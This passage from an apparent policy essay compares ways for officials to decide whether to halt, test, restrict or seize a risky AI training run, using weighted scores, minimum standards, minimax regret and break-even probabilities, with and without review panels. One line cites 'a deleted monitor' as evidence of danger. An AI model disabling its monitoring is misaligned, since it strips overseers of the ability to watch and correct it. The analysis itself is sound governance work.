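Even with better weights, a high score on one criterion can make up for a very low score on another. State custody scores higher than outside testing on average effectiveness, by 6.0 to 5.5 without checks, even though officials could hardly carry it out. The value of averting harm depends on feasibility, since a measure that nobody can carry out averts nothing. The Government Analysis Function treats "it depends" as a sign that adding scores may be invalid. Multiplying harm averted by feasibility would put testing ahead, by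 28 to 18.

### Applying minimum standards first

Officials can avoid this problem by first rejecting any option that falls below a minimum on a criterion they are unwilling to trade away, and then comparing the rest. Under Treasury guidance, for example, they drop options that fail a proposal's "critical success factors". In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) describes safe minimum standards, a similar approach to uncertain risks that discards strategies known to be dangerous.

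Suppose a measure must score at least 5 on each of harm averted, feasibility, evidence disclosed, independence and time limit. The report and testing fail on harm averted, custody fails on feasibility, and every unchecked measure fails on accountability. Only the versions of cutting access and the halt that include checks pass. Officials who want to prevent as much harm as possible would choose the halt, while those who give effectiveness and accountability equal weight would cut access.

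The drawback is that a small difference in scoring can eliminate an option, as when outside testing fails by one point. The standards may also rule out every option. If the training run is due to finish on Thursday, officials might require a speed of at least 8, and no checked measure is that fast. Lawmakers should therefore decide in advance which standard to relax in an emergency. They could, for example, let the panel confirm the trigger two days after the order instead of before it.

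An option that fails on its own may still be useful in combination with others. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes between choosing a single option and choosing a portfolio. For example, officials could stop the run for a week and test the model during that time. A ranking of separate measures can't show how valuable that combination would be.

### Choosing the smallest worst-case regret

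Weighted scores and minimum standards don't directly account for how likely the danger is. If officials have no idea of the probability, they can compare options by regret, which is the extra loss from an option compared with the best option for the same circumstances. They find each option's largest regret across the possible circumstances, then choose the option with the smallest.

In this example, the harm from a dangerous model is 100 if nobody intervenes. The abuse column describes an official who uses the power against a safe project for improper reasons.

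| Option | Loss if the danger is real | Loss in a false alarm | Loss from abuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Fuller report, unchecked | 95 | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| Fuller report, checked | 96 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Outside testing, unchecked | 70 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Outside testing, checked | 75 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Cutting access, unchecked | 45 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Cutting access, checked | 52 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
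| Halt, unchecked | 20 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Halt, checked | 30 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| State custody, unchecked | 45 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| State custody, checked | 60 | 15 | 45 | 45 |

If the danger is real, the unchecked halt is the best option and loses 20. The checked halt loses 30, so its regret is 10. This is the checked halt's largest regret, and the smallest maximum regret of any option in the table. Unchecked custody ranks last, even below waiting.

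Checks reduce the largest regret for a halt and for custody. They increase it for the milder measures, where delay is a greater worry than abuse because an abusive official has less to exploit. Officials might reasonably be allowed to demand a report without prior approval but need a panel's agreement to order a halt.

Anderson and Zachary's *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* explains that these methods appeal to public bodies because nobody has to supply probabilities, but that they have drawbacks. One is that the result can depend on which circumstances officials choose to consider. If they left out abuse, the unchecked halt would rank first, with a largest regret of only 4. Energy planners in Britain have faced the same difficulty. Ofgem's *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020) criticised their reliance on just four scenarios, which neither the regulator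 nor any other body with a public-service remit directly controlled.

Removing one option can also change the order of the others. Suppose a court rules out the unchecked halt. The best remaining option then loses 30 if the danger is real, so the largest regret for unchecked testing falls from 50 to 40. Unchecked testing now ranks above checked custody, whose largest regret stays at 45, although neither option has changed.

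The method also treats the choice as if officials made it only once. In *CSNP*, a note for Britain's energy system operator on possible replacements for the method, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) stress that planners have to allow for decisions they could make later. This matters for AI because officials can decide again with better evidence after a week's halt, but may not be able to once a training run has finished.

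### The break-even probability of a halt

The Treasury allows multi-criteria scoring only for narrowing a long list. To choose from the shortlist, officials have to compare costs with benefits. They can still do this when they don't know an important number, by working out what it would have to be for the choice to change. In a 2014 lecture, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended this method, known as break-even analysis, for benefits that are hard to price. One of his examples is a US rule on rear visibility in cars, which could spare parents the lifelong anguish of having killed their own child. Costs can be hard to price too. A project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of measured costs, figures taken from Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), would be a bad idea only if its unmeasured harm exceeded $5 million.

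For a halt to training, the unknown is p, the probability that the model is dangerous. The harm is again set at 100. An unchecked halt averts 80 percent of the harm if the model is dangerous and loses 4 if it is not. It also carries an expected harm from abuse of 2, for example a 5 percent chance of abuse that does 40 in damage.

net benefit without checks = 80p − 4(1 − p) − 2 = 84p − 6

With checks, the delay reduces the harm averted to 70 percent, and the expected cost of abuse falls to 0.4.

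net benefit with checks = 70p − 4(1 − p) − 0.4 = 74p − 4.4

The break-even probability is the value of p at which the net benefit is zero. It is about 7 percent without checks (6 ÷ 84) and about 6 percent with them (4.4 ÷ 74). So checks can make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, because they reduce the risk of abuse. The two halts are equally good at 16 percent, where the extra harm that the unchecked halt averts (10p) equals the extra harm it causes through abuse (1.6). The unchecked halt is better only when p is above 16 percent.

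| Probability of danger | Net benefit without checks | Net benefit with checks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −3.5 | −2.2 | No halt |
| 6.5% | −0.5 | 0.4 | Checked halt |
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.0 | Checked halt |
| 16% | 7.4 | 7.4 | Either |
| 40% | 27.6 | 25.2 | Unchecked halt |

A halt can pass the break-even test and still be worse than a milder measure. Farber warns that the method encourages agencies to see a choice as all or nothing. When the US Justice Department found that its proposed standards against prison rape easily passed the test, several commentators asked for stronger ones. The department refused, for reasons Farber calls dubious.

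### Acting first and reviewing at once

The unchecked halt beats prior approval at high probabilities only because the panel has to agree before the halt starts. If the halt starts at once and the panel reports within 48 hours, the halt can again avert 80 percent of the harm. Suppose the expected cost of abuse is 0.8, since a malicious official could do some damage before the panel reports. The net benefit is then 84p − 4.8, and the break-even probability is 5.7 percent. This design beats the unchecked halt at every probability, and it beats prior approval whenever a halt is worth ordering.

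That result assumes the panel never ends a halt that was needed. If it ended one justified halt in twenty, the share of harm averted would fall to 76 percent, and the unchecked halt would be better when the probability of danger was above 30 percent. A quick review by people who don't understand the evidence could therefore be worse than none when the danger is likely. The panel would need its members, clearances and access to the company arranged before any emergency.

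The case for prior approval is stronger if abuse does irreversible damage, because even an immediate review cannot undo it. The table below compares the unchecked halt with prior approval when abuse is five times as harmful, whether or not the checks are in place, and when waiting for the panel reduces the harm averted to 40 percent.

| Assumption | Break-even without checks | Break-even with prior approval | When the unchecked halt is better |
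|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7% | 6% | Above 16% |
| Abuse is five times as costly | 17% | 8% | Above 80% |
| Delay is more costly | 7% | 10% | Whenever a halt is worthwhile |
| Both | 17% | 14% | Above 20% |

Officials could also split the order, stopping the run before the review but waiting for approval to copy, transfer or delete the model's files.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

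Nobody has measured the chance that a training run will cause a catastrophe, so a figure of 6 percent may look more scientific than it is. Sunstein thinks break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can at least put an upper or lower limit on what it doesn't know. Farber doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably set such limits. He points out that agencies failed to foresee terrorists using passenger jets as weapons, or a tsunami causing reactors to melt down. Groups that rarely hear dissent may be especially likely to dismiss such events. With AI, officials may also be relying on lagging indicators.

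The best reply is that officials who refuse to use numbers still have to decide, and an order to halt implies that they think the danger is likely enough to justify it. Writing the assumptions down lets others find the mistakes. For example, in the worked example in the British guidance on multi-criteria analysis, one option's score on one criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in another. A reader can check that correcting the option's total from 78.5 to 68.5 would leave it in second place.

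Officials can also use rough numbers to see which disagreements matter. Suppose three experts put the probability of danger at 2, 10 and 40 percent. In the original example, they would disagree about whether to halt the run, and officials should look for better evidence on that question. The experts have less reason to argue about prior approval, which is the better version at 2 and 10 percent and gives up only 2.4 points out of 27.6 at 40 percent. Farber suggests surveying a broad pool of outside experts, which would also make one agency's assumptions more likely to be challenged.

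### The objection that whoever sets the weights sets the result

The example supports this objection, because any of four options can win depending on how much weight effectiveness gets. An official who wanted an unchecked halt could set that weight at 90 percent, leave abuse out of the regret table, or split speed into several similar criteria so that it counted more than once.

Lawmakers can make this harder by setting the weights and minimum standards before anyone knows which company will be involved. The Government Analysis Function separates the subject experts who judge how well an option performs from the people who set the weights. A similar division would stop a security agency that wants an order from controlling both the scores and the weights. Officials should also publish the range of weights over which their choice wins, for example "The checked halt comes first if effectiveness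 has between 60 and 87.5 percent of the weight." Congress would learn much more from that range than from a single total.

None of this makes the weights objective. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much risk of abuse a country should accept in return for a faster response, because that is a political question. Legal Planet notes that in ordinary US regulation the final decision rests with the president and his appointees. That is a reason for Congress to set the weights for AI interventions, since Congress may need to restrain the president's own officials.

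### The objection that catastrophic harm swamps everything else

If the harm could be human extinction, a value of 100 may seem far too low. If it is raised to 10,000 and the other values stay the same, the unchecked halt breaks even at a probability of less than 0.1 percent and beats the checked halt at any probability above 0.16 percent. With a large enough harm, the calculation would justify almost any power on almost any suspicion, so it would no longer help officials choose.

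But the harm from abuse should be assumed to rise too, because a government that controlled a very powerful AI system might use it to stay in power permanently, which could also be a catastrophe. If the harm from abuse rises a hundredfold along with the harm from the run, the unchecked halt is again better than the checked one only above a probability of 16 percent. The break-even probabilities for halting still fall, to about 2.5 percent without checks and 0.6 percent with them. So a greater danger justifies halting a run on weaker evidence, but it does not by itself justify removing the checks.

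This reply is weaker for a brief halt that gives officials little opportunity for abuse. In that case catastrophic harm should dominate, and waiting until the danger was more likely than not would be a mistake. But anyone can imagine a tiny chance of disaster for any project, so the trigger has to provide some protection against far-fetched claims. Officials should need specific evidence, such as a deleted monitor, before they start calculating.

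People who think averages give too little weight to disaster can instead limit its probability, an approach Farber calls a reliability constraint. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and a model has a 4 percent chance of being dangerous. In the original example, neither halt passes the break-even test. But waiting leaves a 4 percent chance of catastrophe and a halt with prior approval leaves 1.2 percent, both above the limit. An immediate halt with review within 48 hours would leave 0.96 percent, even if the panel wrongly ended one justified halt in twenty. Lawmakers who adopt such a limit should also set one for the chance of irreversible abuse.
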